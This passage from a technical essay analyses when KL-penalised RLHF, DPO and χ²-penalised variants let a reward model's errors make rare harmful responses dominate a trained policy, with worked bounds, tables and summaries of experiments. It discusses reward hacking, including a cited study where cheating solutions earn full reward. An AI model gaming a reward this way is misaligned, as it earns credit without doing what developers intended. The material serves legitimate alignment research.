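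With λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the third response makes up 39% of the policy's output, even though the mean squared error on the data is only 0.0025. This error would not change the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and both are off by the same amount. Since the reference policy never gives the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the penalised objective is minus infinity.

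RLHF avoids this because it samples responses from the policy in training and computes the penalty on those samples. If the policy began giving the third response, the penalty would apply at once. DPO computes its density ratios only on responses in the dataset, so probability can shift to other responses undetected. Song and colleagues prove that IPO, a related method, can fail in the same way, and show that global coverage would be enough to prevent the failure in DPO.

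A real language model gives every response some probability, so its divergence would be very large instead of infinite, but the leak is still possible. In practice, the loss that DPO minimises evidently does not determine how far the policy moves. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports pairs of DPO runs whose validation losses differed by at most 0.005 nats but whose KL divergences differed by a factor of 2.9 to 4.1.

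### What the proof leaves open

Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the learned reward had no upper limit, because a high enough score on the third response would shift the policy towards it. This narrows the gap between their result and the theorem of Fluri and colleagues. But they consider an unbounded reward unrealistic for a neural network, and point out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

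In an appendix, they also construct a rare and badly misjudged response, much like the one in the two-answer example. Its reference probability is 1/n⁴, and its learned reward is too high by n. They use this construction against DPO, but the only part specific to DPO is that n can grow without bound.

The other concession is that Song and colleagues have to assume C is reasonably small. If a policy gives a response with probability p, the density ratio on that response can be as large as roughly exp(KL/p). They conjecture that RLHF would have no useful guarantee if the data covered only the best policy, because the KL penalty is too weak to make training conservative enough.

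The assumption is strong. Suppose q = 10^-6, λ = 0.1, and the learned reward scores the bad answer 1 higher than the good one, when its true reward is 1 lower. The learned scores span a range of 1, so the KL limit is 10 nats. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can give the bad answer 76% of the time, which makes C at least 760,000. The proof's upper bound on the shortfall is then over 2,000, which is correct but useless because true rewards run from 0 to 1. The bound is also far too pessimistic, since the trained policy gives the bad answer only about 2% of the time.

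### A direct bound on rare responses

The formula for π_opt gives a much better bound without any assumption about coverage. Let q now be the total reference probability of all the bad responses to a prompt. Let the headroom H be the most by which the learned reward can rate one of them above a typical response, where "typical" means the average score of the other responses. The odds of a bad response under the new policy are

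Σ_bad π_ref · exp(r̂/λ) / Σ_other π_ref · exp(r̂/λ) ≤ q/(1 − q) · exp(H/λ)

The top sum is at most q times the exponential of the highest permitted score. The bottom sum is at least (1 − q) times the exponential of the average score, because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. For small q, the bound is approximately q · exp(H/λ). The bound is exact when all the bad responses have the highest permitted score and all the others share a single score.

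For q = 10^-6 and H = 1, the worst case is:

| Penalty weight λ | H/λ | Largest multiple of the old odds | Largest probability of a bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 13.8 | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The turning point is at λ = H/ln(1/q), here 0.072. The worst case rises from 1% to 99% as λ falls from 0.108 to 0.054, so a developer who halves the penalty to get a more helpful model could cross that entire range in one step. Making the bad responses a thousand times rarer, at 10^-9, only lowers the turning point to 0.048.

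Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, arrive at nearly the same bound while studying a different problem. They train models on long reasoning tasks in which a correct solution earns up to R_max and everything else earns nothing. If correct solutions have probability p under the reference policy, they prove that

D_TV(π_opt, π_ref) ≤ (exp(R_max/λ) − 1) · p

Here D_TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses. For bad responses instead of correct solutions, p becomes q and R_max becomes H. Adding the original q then gives a new probability of at most q · exp(H/λ), as before.

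Zeng and colleagues see this as a drawback, because it means a model trained with the penalty learns little from rare successes. The formula treats rare successes and rare failures alike, so a penalty strong enough to suppress an overrated harmful answer also suppresses a brilliant answer that the reference policy seldom gives. Developers therefore have a constant reason to weaken the penalty.

### Why both theorems can be true

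Fluri and colleagues fix λ and allow any reward model with low error on the data, however high its scores go. If a response's q is small enough, at least one of these models gives it the lead it needs to take over the trained policy. Song and colleagues limit the scores first. A response with q well below exp(−H/λ) then cannot take over, because it would need a larger lead than the reward model can give it. The two results are compatible, and the practical disagreement is about the size of H/λ.

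With limited headroom, the dangerous responses lie in a band. They must be rare enough for labellers to miss them and common enough for the reward model's error to lift them. With n pairs, a response probably goes unseen if q is below about 1/(2n). It can reach half of the new policy's output only if q is at least about exp(−H/λ). The band is therefore empty when

H/λ < ln(2n)

For 100,000 pairs, ln(2n) is 12.2, so with H = 1 any λ above 0.082 eliminates the band. At λ = 0.05, the band covers kinds of response with reference probabilities between about two in a billion and five in a million. But the band is based on a limit of half of all output, which is very lax for harmful answers. Keeping unseen responses below 1% of output requires H/λ under 7.6, so λ must be above 0.13.

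The logarithm also appears in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how far a policy should move from its starting point given a certain amount of preference data. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction s of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With n comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

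σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2sn)})

Once K passes about ln(2sn), further drift cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. With s = 1 and n = 100,000, that point is again 12.2 nats. It matches the earlier figure because n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, and concentrating on one of 2n equally likely responses requires a KL divergence of ln(2n) nats.

Aouad and colleagues also tested the shape of this law. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then fitted much smaller reward models to the labels. The square root of the logarithm of n described the results well, with R² between 97% and 99%. This supports the claim that the safe budget grows slowly, but it does not establish that 12 nats is the right limit for a real system, because in the theoretical model a label gives no information about any other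 response.

### One string or a whole class

All these figures depend on what q refers to. If q is the probability of one particular harmful answer, RLHF looks safe, because that probability is tiny. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^-60. Raising it to even odds would take H/λ = 139, or a lead of 13.9 at λ = 0.1.

But people can write instructions for making a gas in a huge number of ways, and the reward model may overrate all of them for the same reason. Training then raises their probabilities together. If a class has total probability q and all its members have the same learned reward, training multiplies that total by exp(r̂/λ)/Z, however many strings share it. A class with q = 10^-6 needs a lead of only 1.38 at λ = 0.1, even if each of its members has a probability of 10^-60.

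*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses this property to study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. In its set-up, solutions that cheat and solutions that work can both receive a reward of 1. On each prompt, the ideal KL-penalised policy multiplies the probabilities of both groups by the same factor, so the cheating share of rewarded solutions stays exactly what it was under the reference policy, regardless of the probabilities of individual strings.

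The right q is therefore the total probability of the responses that the reward model overrates by about the same amount. If it overrates every set of gas instructions, q includes their total probability. If it overrates only those in one odd style, q includes only the probability of those. If the error is confined to a single string of optimised gibberish, q is that string's own probability and the penalty is excellent protection. The argument from rarity holds for isolated errors like this one, but not for errors that generalise.

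The same distinction weakens Song and colleagues' theorem if coverage is measured over complete strings. A policy within 10 nats of the reference can still put about 7% of its probability on a string that has probability 10^-60 under the reference, which makes C larger than 10^58. Their guarantee can be informative for language models only if coverage is defined over groups of responses, or over features that the reward model shares between responses.

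### Two ways to measure failure

Fluri and colleagues measure regret using true reward alone. Song and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward before measuring the shortfall, so their measure leaves out any regret that the penalty itself causes.

In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses among K actions for T rounds and observes a noisy reward each time. When the penalty λ is strong, the learner's total penalised regret grows like (K/λ) · log² T. When it is weak, the total grows roughly like √(KT), as it does without a penalty. Ji and colleagues caution that a method with logarithmic penalised regret may not have the best ordinary regret, because a strong penalty changes the target to a policy close to the reference.

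For example, suppose the reference policy gives dangerous advice in 30% of its answers, the reward model is perfect, safe answers are worth 1 and dangerous ones 0, and λ = 1. The trained policy still gives dangerous advice 13.6% of the time. Its shortfall by the measure of Song and colleagues is zero, because it maximises the penalised objective, but its regret is 0.136.

This difference matters less when the reference policy is already good. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so the highest achievable penalised reward is at least the reference policy's true reward. A policy with a penalised shortfall of s therefore has a true reward at most s below the reference policy's. If the reference policy gives a bad answer one time in a million, a small shortfall also guarantees low regret.

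In the example with q = 10^-6 and a lead of 1, regret is 0.022 and the penalised shortfall is 0.041 at λ = 0.1, but they rise to 0.998 and 1.69 at λ = 0.05. Both measures show the failure, so the two sides' disagreement over whether such a chatbot is protected still depends on H/λ, not on the choice of measure.

### How far trained policies move

Song and colleagues measured the divergence on TL;DR, a benchmark in which models summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They compared DPO with their own method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy being trained. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

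| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO moved the policy less and produced better summaries, which supports the claim that penalties work better on the policy's own samples. It also took longer to train, and Song and colleagues report that it still trailed full RLHF on win rate.

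Even the smallest of these divergences is large enough to matter here. A policy can move entirely to a class of responses with a reference probability of one in a million at a KL divergence of only ln(10^6) = 13.8 nats. A policy that has moved 27 nats could have done that with about half of its divergence. Most of the movement was presumably harmless changes in wording and length, but we can't confirm this from the KL figure alone.

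Online RLHF usually stays closer to the reference policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, calls a KL of 3 to 10 nats the healthy range during training, though this is a rule of thumb and not a measurement. If the reference policy gives some class of answers one time in a million, the trained policy could give it 26% of the time at 3 nats and 76% of the time at 10. A KL in the healthy range is therefore weak evidence of safety. The limit on the reward model's scores is stronger protection, because it determines whether such a policy could be the optimum.

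Recent experiments suggest that the penalty stabilises training. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models on TL;DR with either a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output that did not use a reference policy. With the bonus, the 2.8B model over-optimised in every configuration, even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower than one at which the KL-penalised version was stable. They explain that the KL penalty restrains the policy more strongly as it drifts, whereas the bonus rewards further drift. However, they ran each configuration only once, and the 1B and 6.9B models were stable with the bonus at low learning rates.

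The evidence also partly supports the contrast with DPO. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. As DPO moved away from the reference policy, it kept getting better at predicting held-out preferences, but its win rate against the reference policy rose and then fell. RLHF's learned reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At the same low KL, however, DPO had the higher win rate, so its weakness appeared only with further drift. These experiments measured general quality, and a harmful answer that appeared once in a thousand responses would barely change a win rate.

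### Whether developers still use the penalty

The defence assumes that training includes a KL penalty with a large enough weight. The penalty remains common in RLHF with a learned reward, and *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls it the most common way to limit reward hacking. But its weight is often small. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists values of 0.01, 0.005, 0.1 and 0.01 for its four models, and open-instruct, Ai2's public training code, uses 0.05.

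The effect of these weights depends on the scale of the rewards. At λ = 0.1, a one-in-a-million class reaches even odds with a reward lead of 1.4. The required lead falls to 0.69 at λ = 0.05, 0.14 at 0.01, and 0.07 at 0.005. If H is around 1, three of those four models and the open-instruct setting are on the unsafe side of the turning point. Developers generally choose λ for performance on ordinary responses, which doesn't ensure that it is large enough to contain a rare error.

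Some recipes also change the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces it with the current policy, and finds that this works better than starting with a weaker penalty. If each round converges and the reward model stays the same, k rounds with penalty λ produce the same policy as one round with penalty λ/k from the original reference. Two rounds at λ = 0.1 are then equivalent to one at λ = 0.05, which raises the worst case in the table above from 2.2% to 99.8%.

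Training for reasoning and tool use has largely moved away from the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026) tried several weights on mathematical reasoning, found little difference and set λ to zero. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert reports that GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

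Lambert explains that developers now worry more about the gap between the model being updated and the slightly different copy that generated its training samples. The newer safeguards limit that gap but do not keep the policy close to its original behaviour. He also argues that automatic correctness checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are, which makes the change reasonable for mathematics and code. But if a learned reward still scores some responses and λ is zero, exp(H/λ) has no upper limit for any positive H, so the defence from bounded rewards no longer applies.

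## The argument that the penalty should change, not the data

Developers who keep a penalty can use one other than the KL divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter one in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They study a developer who samples every pair from the reference policy and cannot collect more. They note that new comparisons would help too, but often cost too much. When training on such data makes a policy worse, either the data contained too little information for any method to succeed, or the method used the information badly. Huang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the method. In their view, KL is too weak a measure of how little information the data contain about a response.

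### Averaging the density ratio itself

Their replacement is the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. For each prompt it equals

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · ( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1 )²

Expanding the square gives a form that is easier to interpret:

D_χ² = ½ (C_π − 1), where C_π = Σ_y π(y | x) · π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)

C_π is the average density ratio over the new policy's own responses, which Raheja and Pochhi bound in their definition of coverage. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it is far less sensitive to rare responses. For the policy that gives the gas instructions in 1% of its answers, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C_π is about 101 and the χ² divergence is about 50.

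The average density ratio also limits how much less accurate the reward model can become when the policy changes. Let d(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π |d| = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |d| ] ≤ √( C_π · E_ref[d²] )

So the average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C_π times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's. Suppose the reward model overrates only the gas instructions, by 2.6 as in the two-answer example. Its root-mean-square error on reference samples is then 0.0026. For the policy that gives those instructions 1% of the time, the average error is 0.026, just under the limit of √101 × 0.0026. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for differences between rewards, which are all we can learn from comparisons.

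### How far a rare response can rise

In practice they add the χ² and KL divergences together, with the same weight λ on both. The χ² penalty alone can push some responses' probabilities to exactly zero, and the KL term prevents this. (*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same sum and also keeps the KL term.) The optimal policy under this mixed penalty satisfies

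φ( π_opt/π_ref ) = r̂/λ + a constant for the prompt, where φ(z) = z + log z

Under KL alone, φ(z) would be log z, so the density ratio would grow exponentially with the reward. The mixed penalty adds z, which soon outweighs log z, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. If rewards span a range R, the largest possible ratio is about exp(R/λ) under KL and 1 + R/λ under the mixed penalty, up to constant factors.

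For the gas instructions, let q = 10^-6 and H = 1. The density ratio for ordinary answers stays close to 1, where φ equals 1, so the ratio z for the instructions solves z + log z = 1 + H/λ. At λ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 11, which gives z = 8.8. The instructions then make up about one answer in 100,000, compared with about 2% under a KL penalty.

| Penalty weight λ | Worst case under KL | Worst case under the mixed penalty |
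|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.00045% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.00088% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.0096% |

The limit applies to every string, so it also applies to the total probability of a class of strings, however many there are.

In the two-answer example, at least, the mixed penalty also stops a reward model with arbitrarily small expected error from causing the failure in the theorem of Fluri and colleagues. Under KL, the reward lead required for the bad answer to make up 90% of the output grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the answer's share of the data. Under the mixed penalty, the required lead grows in proportion to 1/q, so the expected reward error stays about the same as q shrinks. At λ = 0.1, the lead must be about 90,000 when q = 10^-6 and a million times larger when q = 10^-12, and the expected error is 0.09 in both cases. A reward model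 with a lower expected error cannot cause this failure, no matter how rare the bad answer is.

Comparing the two penalties at the same λ favors the mixed one, because a developer could also keep the density ratio to 8.8 with the KL penalty by raising λ to 0.46. A rare response with a lead of 0.3 would then become only 1.9 times as common, compared with 2.9 times under the mixed penalty at λ = 0.1. For the same worst-case density ratio, the mixed penalty therefore lets the policy increase the probability of responses with moderate leads by more, whether or not they deserve those leads.

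*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applies a similar remedy to the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. It replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, which reweights responses by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential. It proves that this change keeps the learned reward bounded at a fixed distance from the reference policy.

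### χPO as a change to DPO

DPO treats λ log(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), replaces the logarithm with φ. Its loss on a labelled pair is

−log σ( clip[ λφ(z_w) − λφ(z_l) ] )

where z_w and z_l are the density ratios of the winner and the loser, and the clip keeps the difference within twice the reward range. The rest of DPO stays the same.

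When a response becomes ten times as common as under the reference policy, its implied reward rises by 2.3λ in DPO and by 11.3λ in χPO. When it becomes a thousand times as common, the reward rises by 6.9λ in DPO and by 1,006λ in χPO. A χPO policy can therefore fit a given preference with a much smaller increase in the winner's probability. For ratios far below 1, the logarithm dominates φ, so χPO can push losing responses down about as freely as DPO does.

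Like DPO, χPO computes its loss only on responses in the dataset, so its guarantee also has to assume that implied rewards differ by at most some V between any two possible responses, including ones nobody sampled. This assumption rules out the leak that Song and colleagues found in DPO. Huang and colleagues say that developers can measure and control V, but concede in an appendix that checking every pair of responses may be impractical. They also analyse χ²-RLHF, which fits an explicit reward model with bounded scores and adds the χ² penalty during reinforcement learning. Its guarantee does not involve V, but the method has to cap very large density ratios inside the penalty to keep estimates from samples reliable.

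### Pessimism and what it guarantees

The χ² penalty is a form of pessimism: it lowers a response's score more when the data contain less information about that response. Researchers have long used pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The learner subtracts an amount at least as large as the likely error from each estimate before comparing them, so that overestimating a response doesn't give it an advantage.

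The transfer inequality shows why χ² is the right penalty. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference samples is ε, its errors can inflate a policy's score by at most √C_π · ε. The penalty subtracts about λC_π/2, which grows faster with C_π, so the inflation never exceeds the penalty by more than ε²/(2λ), however far the policy moves. But the penalty also lowers the scores of good policies, by an amount that grows with their C_π.

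Combining the two effects gives the guarantee for χPO. For any policy π* that one chooses for comparison, and with λ tuned to it, the shortfall in true reward satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_χPO) ≤ constant · V · e^(2R) · √( C_π* · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| counts the policies that training could return. The bound depends only on how well the data cover π*, a condition called single-policy coverage. Methods without pessimism generally need global coverage, also called all-policy coverage.

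On the chemicals prompt, a natural comparison is the reference policy restricted to its safe answers. That restricted policy has a C of 1/(1 − q), just over 1, whereas all-policy coverage must allow for a C of a million. So with enough data, χPO should do nearly as well as the restricted policy even if no labeller sees the instructions.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a mediocre response, worth ½, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. Otherwise it gives a worthless response. About one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the reward model can swap their values and still fit the data. If it does, with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 69% of the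 time. The policy with the mixed penalty gives that response 0.05% of the time and the mediocre one 99.9% of the time.

A larger λ would protect the KL policy here, so the construction includes a second prompt on which a large λ hurts performance. On unlucky datasets, the KL policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n for any λ, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons at the 1/√n rate, but at the 1/log n rate it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

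### Other ways to be pessimistic

In 2024, several groups proposed adding a supervised loss to DPO, so that training also raises the probability of the reference policy's own responses. They aim to find the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. To get a simple loss, they swap the order of the two optimisations, choosing the reward function before the policy. Huang and colleagues point out that the proof for this step requires a convex set of candidate reward functions, meaning that any blend of two candidates is also a candidate, and that neural networks do not satisfy this condition. When the dataset contains neither rare response, the method fails just as DPO does. The reference policy gives both rare responses equally often, so the supervised loss has the same value for the right policy and the wrong one.

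The KL penalty may be less responsible for the problem than Huang and colleagues suggest. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, keep the ordinary KL penalty and put the pessimism into the reward. They subtract from each response's score an allowance for how much two reward functions that nearly agree on the data could disagree about that response. If every response has its own score, the allowance grows like 1/√q as responses become rarer. They prove that this method needs only single-policy coverage and that, in general, no method using a KL objective can do without that coverage.

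Zhao and colleagues prove a result for penalties such as χ² that sounds stronger, because it requires neither a coverage condition nor a pessimistic reward. However, they measure the shortfall on the penalised objective, so their result leaves out any regret that a strict penalty causes.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes the same approach further by training the reward model to be pessimistic and then optimising without any penalty, with a performance guarantee relative to policies that the data cover. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally for working on the reward, on the grounds that a KL penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do but "does not repair the proxy itself". That objection applies to a χ² penalty too. However, pessimistic rewards require estimating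 the uncertainty of a large network's scores, which is difficult, whereas a density ratio needs only two probabilities that the developer can already compute.

### The summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training pairs. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries for 512 prompts against the summaries in the supervised training set, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

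| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, with λ = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods performed almost equally well. χPO did better when the penalty was weak or training ran long, as the theory predicts. The χPO policies also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same λ.

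But only one of the six χPO settings used the full χ² penalty. Large density ratios sometimes made training unstable, so the researchers ran a small search over softer versions. In the other five settings, they used a divergence of order 1.25, which lies between KL and χ² and replaces z in φ with z^(1/4). At λ = 0.005, they also cut the weight of the KL term to a tenth. With these changes, a response with q = 10^-6 and a lead of 1 could still take all of the policy's probability, whereas the full mixed penalty would limit it to 0.02%. The experiments therefore support stricter penalties as a way to avoid general decline, but they provide little evidence on whether the versions that trained well would keep a rare harmful response rare.

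The instability arises because an answer's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If training makes each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 190 million, although its logarithm is only 19. If no density ratio exceeds 11, the policy stays within 2.4 nats of the reference, below the 3 to 10 nats that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls healthy.

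### Importance weighting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, reweight the preference pairs instead of changing the penalty. They show that DPO's loss approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is near the reference. To correct this, they multiply the loss on each pair by the density ratios of its two responses, so that the old pairs can stand in for samples from the current policy.

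They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TL;DR, using a separate reward model both to label the training data and to evaluate the results. At λ = 0.01, every earlier method they tried except χPO over-optimised, including DPO with a supervised loss. Performance with these methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Performance with importance-weighted DPO did not decline, and its policy settled about 30 nats from the reference policy.

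On other data, χPO's results were mixed. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with GPT-4 as the judge, χPO's answers beat the dataset's chosen ones 67.2% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 74.0% for importance weighting. χPO also came last on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, but first on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following.

Importance weighting can't help with a response that is missing from the data, since there is no pair to reweight. It also does little for a response that appears only once. In principle, its pair gains weight as the policy moves towards that response, but very large weights make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them. A cap of about 2.7 gave the best win rate. Most of the benefit seems to come from shrinking the weights of pairs that the policy has moved away from, which in effect stops training early.

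### Limits of the guarantee

The factor e^(2R) in χPO's guarantee is the square of the odds that the best response beats the worst. If judges reject the gas instructions 999 times in 1,000, this factor is about a million. With 100,000 comparisons and every other factor set to 1, the bound is then above 3,000, far more than any possible shortfall. Huang and colleagues explain that the exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier guarantees of this type. When judges nearly always agree, it is hard to tell from comparisons how large a reward gap is. A response wins 99.3% of the time with a lead of 5 and 99.8% with a lead of 6. The limit of 1 + R/λ on density ratios does not contain this exponential factor, so it is the more useful result for rare harmful responses.

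The best λ depends on the coverage and true reward of the policies one wants to match, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose λ from data. A default proportional to 1/√n works for every comparison policy at once, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C, which makes it ten times larger for a policy with C = 100.

There is some evidence that a χ² penalty makes the choice of λ less delicate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proved that optimising a reward with this penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward if the two rewards correlate under a base policy's behaviour, even though the correlation may fail elsewhere. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF, χ² tended to be less sensitive to λ than KL and often gave a higher true reward.

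A further assumption concerns where the data come from. The density ratio measures distance from the reference policy, and it measures uncertainty only if the comparisons came from that policy too. This is the very sampling practice that the theorem of Fluri and colleagues calls unsafe. When the comparisons come from a pool of other models, the penalty treats the reference policy's common responses as familiar even if the reward model has hardly seen them. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a good starting policy can then lose much of its probability on a high-reward response, because too few comparisons made that response look worse than it is. The result covers DPO, IPO and χPO alike. (*SquareχPO* (2025) deals with a different departure from the ideal set-up, in which labels are noisy or randomised for privacy.)

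### What caution costs

Zeng and colleagues complain that KL holds back rare successes, but the mixed penalty holds them back even more. Suppose an excellent answer has a reference probability of 10^-4 and a deserved lead of 1. At λ = 0.1, KL training raises it to 69% of the output, while the mixed penalty limits it to 0.09%. Developers who want a model to learn something new would have to lower λ a lot, which would also loosen the limit on bad responses.

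He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, regard even the usual KL penalty as too restrictive for this reason. They assign a share α of the penalty to moving away from the initial policy and the remaining 1 − α to moving away from the current one. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a language-model judge preferred the resulting model to the initial one in 88–90% of comparisons, against 81% for standard training. But the divided penalty gives weaker protection. If training converges and the reward model stays the same, it has the same optimum as an ordinary KL penalty of weight αλ. With α = 0.5, this weakens the penalty as much as resetting the reference policy once.

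The conflict between safety and improvement is strongest when the data are fixed. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead analyse training that collects a new comparison in every round, for a broad family of penalties that includes KL and the mixed penalty. They prove that the total penalised shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the choice of penalty affects only a constant factor.

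## How reward models score responses that were never compared

Fluri and colleagues' theorem requires a reward model that badly overrates a rare response, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Training could produce one if labellers compare the response once and the label is wrong. It could also do so if nobody compares the response, because its score then depends entirely on what the network learned from other responses.

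### One wrong label

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) studies the effect of a wrong label in a bandit problem with three actions, called arms, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times and arm 1 with arm 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, arm 1 should win 73% of comparisons against either of the others. A thousand comparisons are enough to score arm 2 accurately, but arm 3 has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison and so being wrongly labelled as better than arm 1.

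If it does, a reward model that scores each arm separately, and trains until the loss stops falling, gives arm 3 an infinite lead over the best arm, because arm 3 has never lost. (If arm 1 wins instead, arm 3's score falls without limit, which doesn't lead the policy to a bad arm.)

The theorem extends this to any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. For each size n, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. With the same probability, a policy that picks the highest-scoring arm has a regret of 1. Arm 3 has a 1/n chance of appearing in each comparison, so it appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets. It wins that comparison 27% of the time, so it appears once and wins in roughly 10% of datasets.

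For the failure to persist as the dataset grows, arm 3 has to become rarer, because the fitted rewards converge to the true ones for any fixed sampling probability. The vulnerable responses are therefore those that appear about once in a dataset of a given size. This result is more worrying than a proof that a bad reward model exists, because here the standard fitting procedure produces one about a tenth of the time.

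The 27% is high because arm 3 is only slightly worse than arm 1. If judges reject the gas instructions 999 times in 1,000, a single comparison gives the reward model the wrong label only 0.1% of the time. But a real dataset contains many rare kinds of response. With a thousand of them, each compared once, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the wrong label. Zhu and colleagues note that adding arms to their example can also bring the probability of failure close to 1.

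Scores also become infinite only if training never ends, and the lead from a single label grows only with the logarithm of training time. Developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data, because the loss on held-out comparisons tends to rise after that. Zhu and colleagues explain that stopping early helps because, if all arms start with the same score, each arm's score after one gradient step is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The score therefore depends on the amount of evidence in an arm's favour as well as its share of wins. Suppose arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of their thousand comparisons, then loses its only comparison with arm 3 because of a wrong label. The net counts are +461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and +1 for arm 3, so arm 3 remains far behind arm 1.

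This protection is less certain for language models, where almost every response in the dataset appears only once. It then depends on how often the features that responses share appear in the dataset.

### Smoothing the labels

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to let the labels change during training. After each pass, they replace the label y of a pair with a blend of the old label and the reward model's current prediction:

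y ← (1 − β) · y + β · σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))

The label starts at 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost. For a pair of arms with many comparisons, the scores fit the data before the labels have moved much. For a pair with one comparison, the scores barely move in each pass, so the prediction stays near 0.5 and pulls the label towards 0.5 before the reward model can fit it. The developer must choose β so that labels change faster than the scores of rare pairs but more slowly than those of common ones. Training must also stop in time, because every label eventually settles at 0.5 and the scores become equal.

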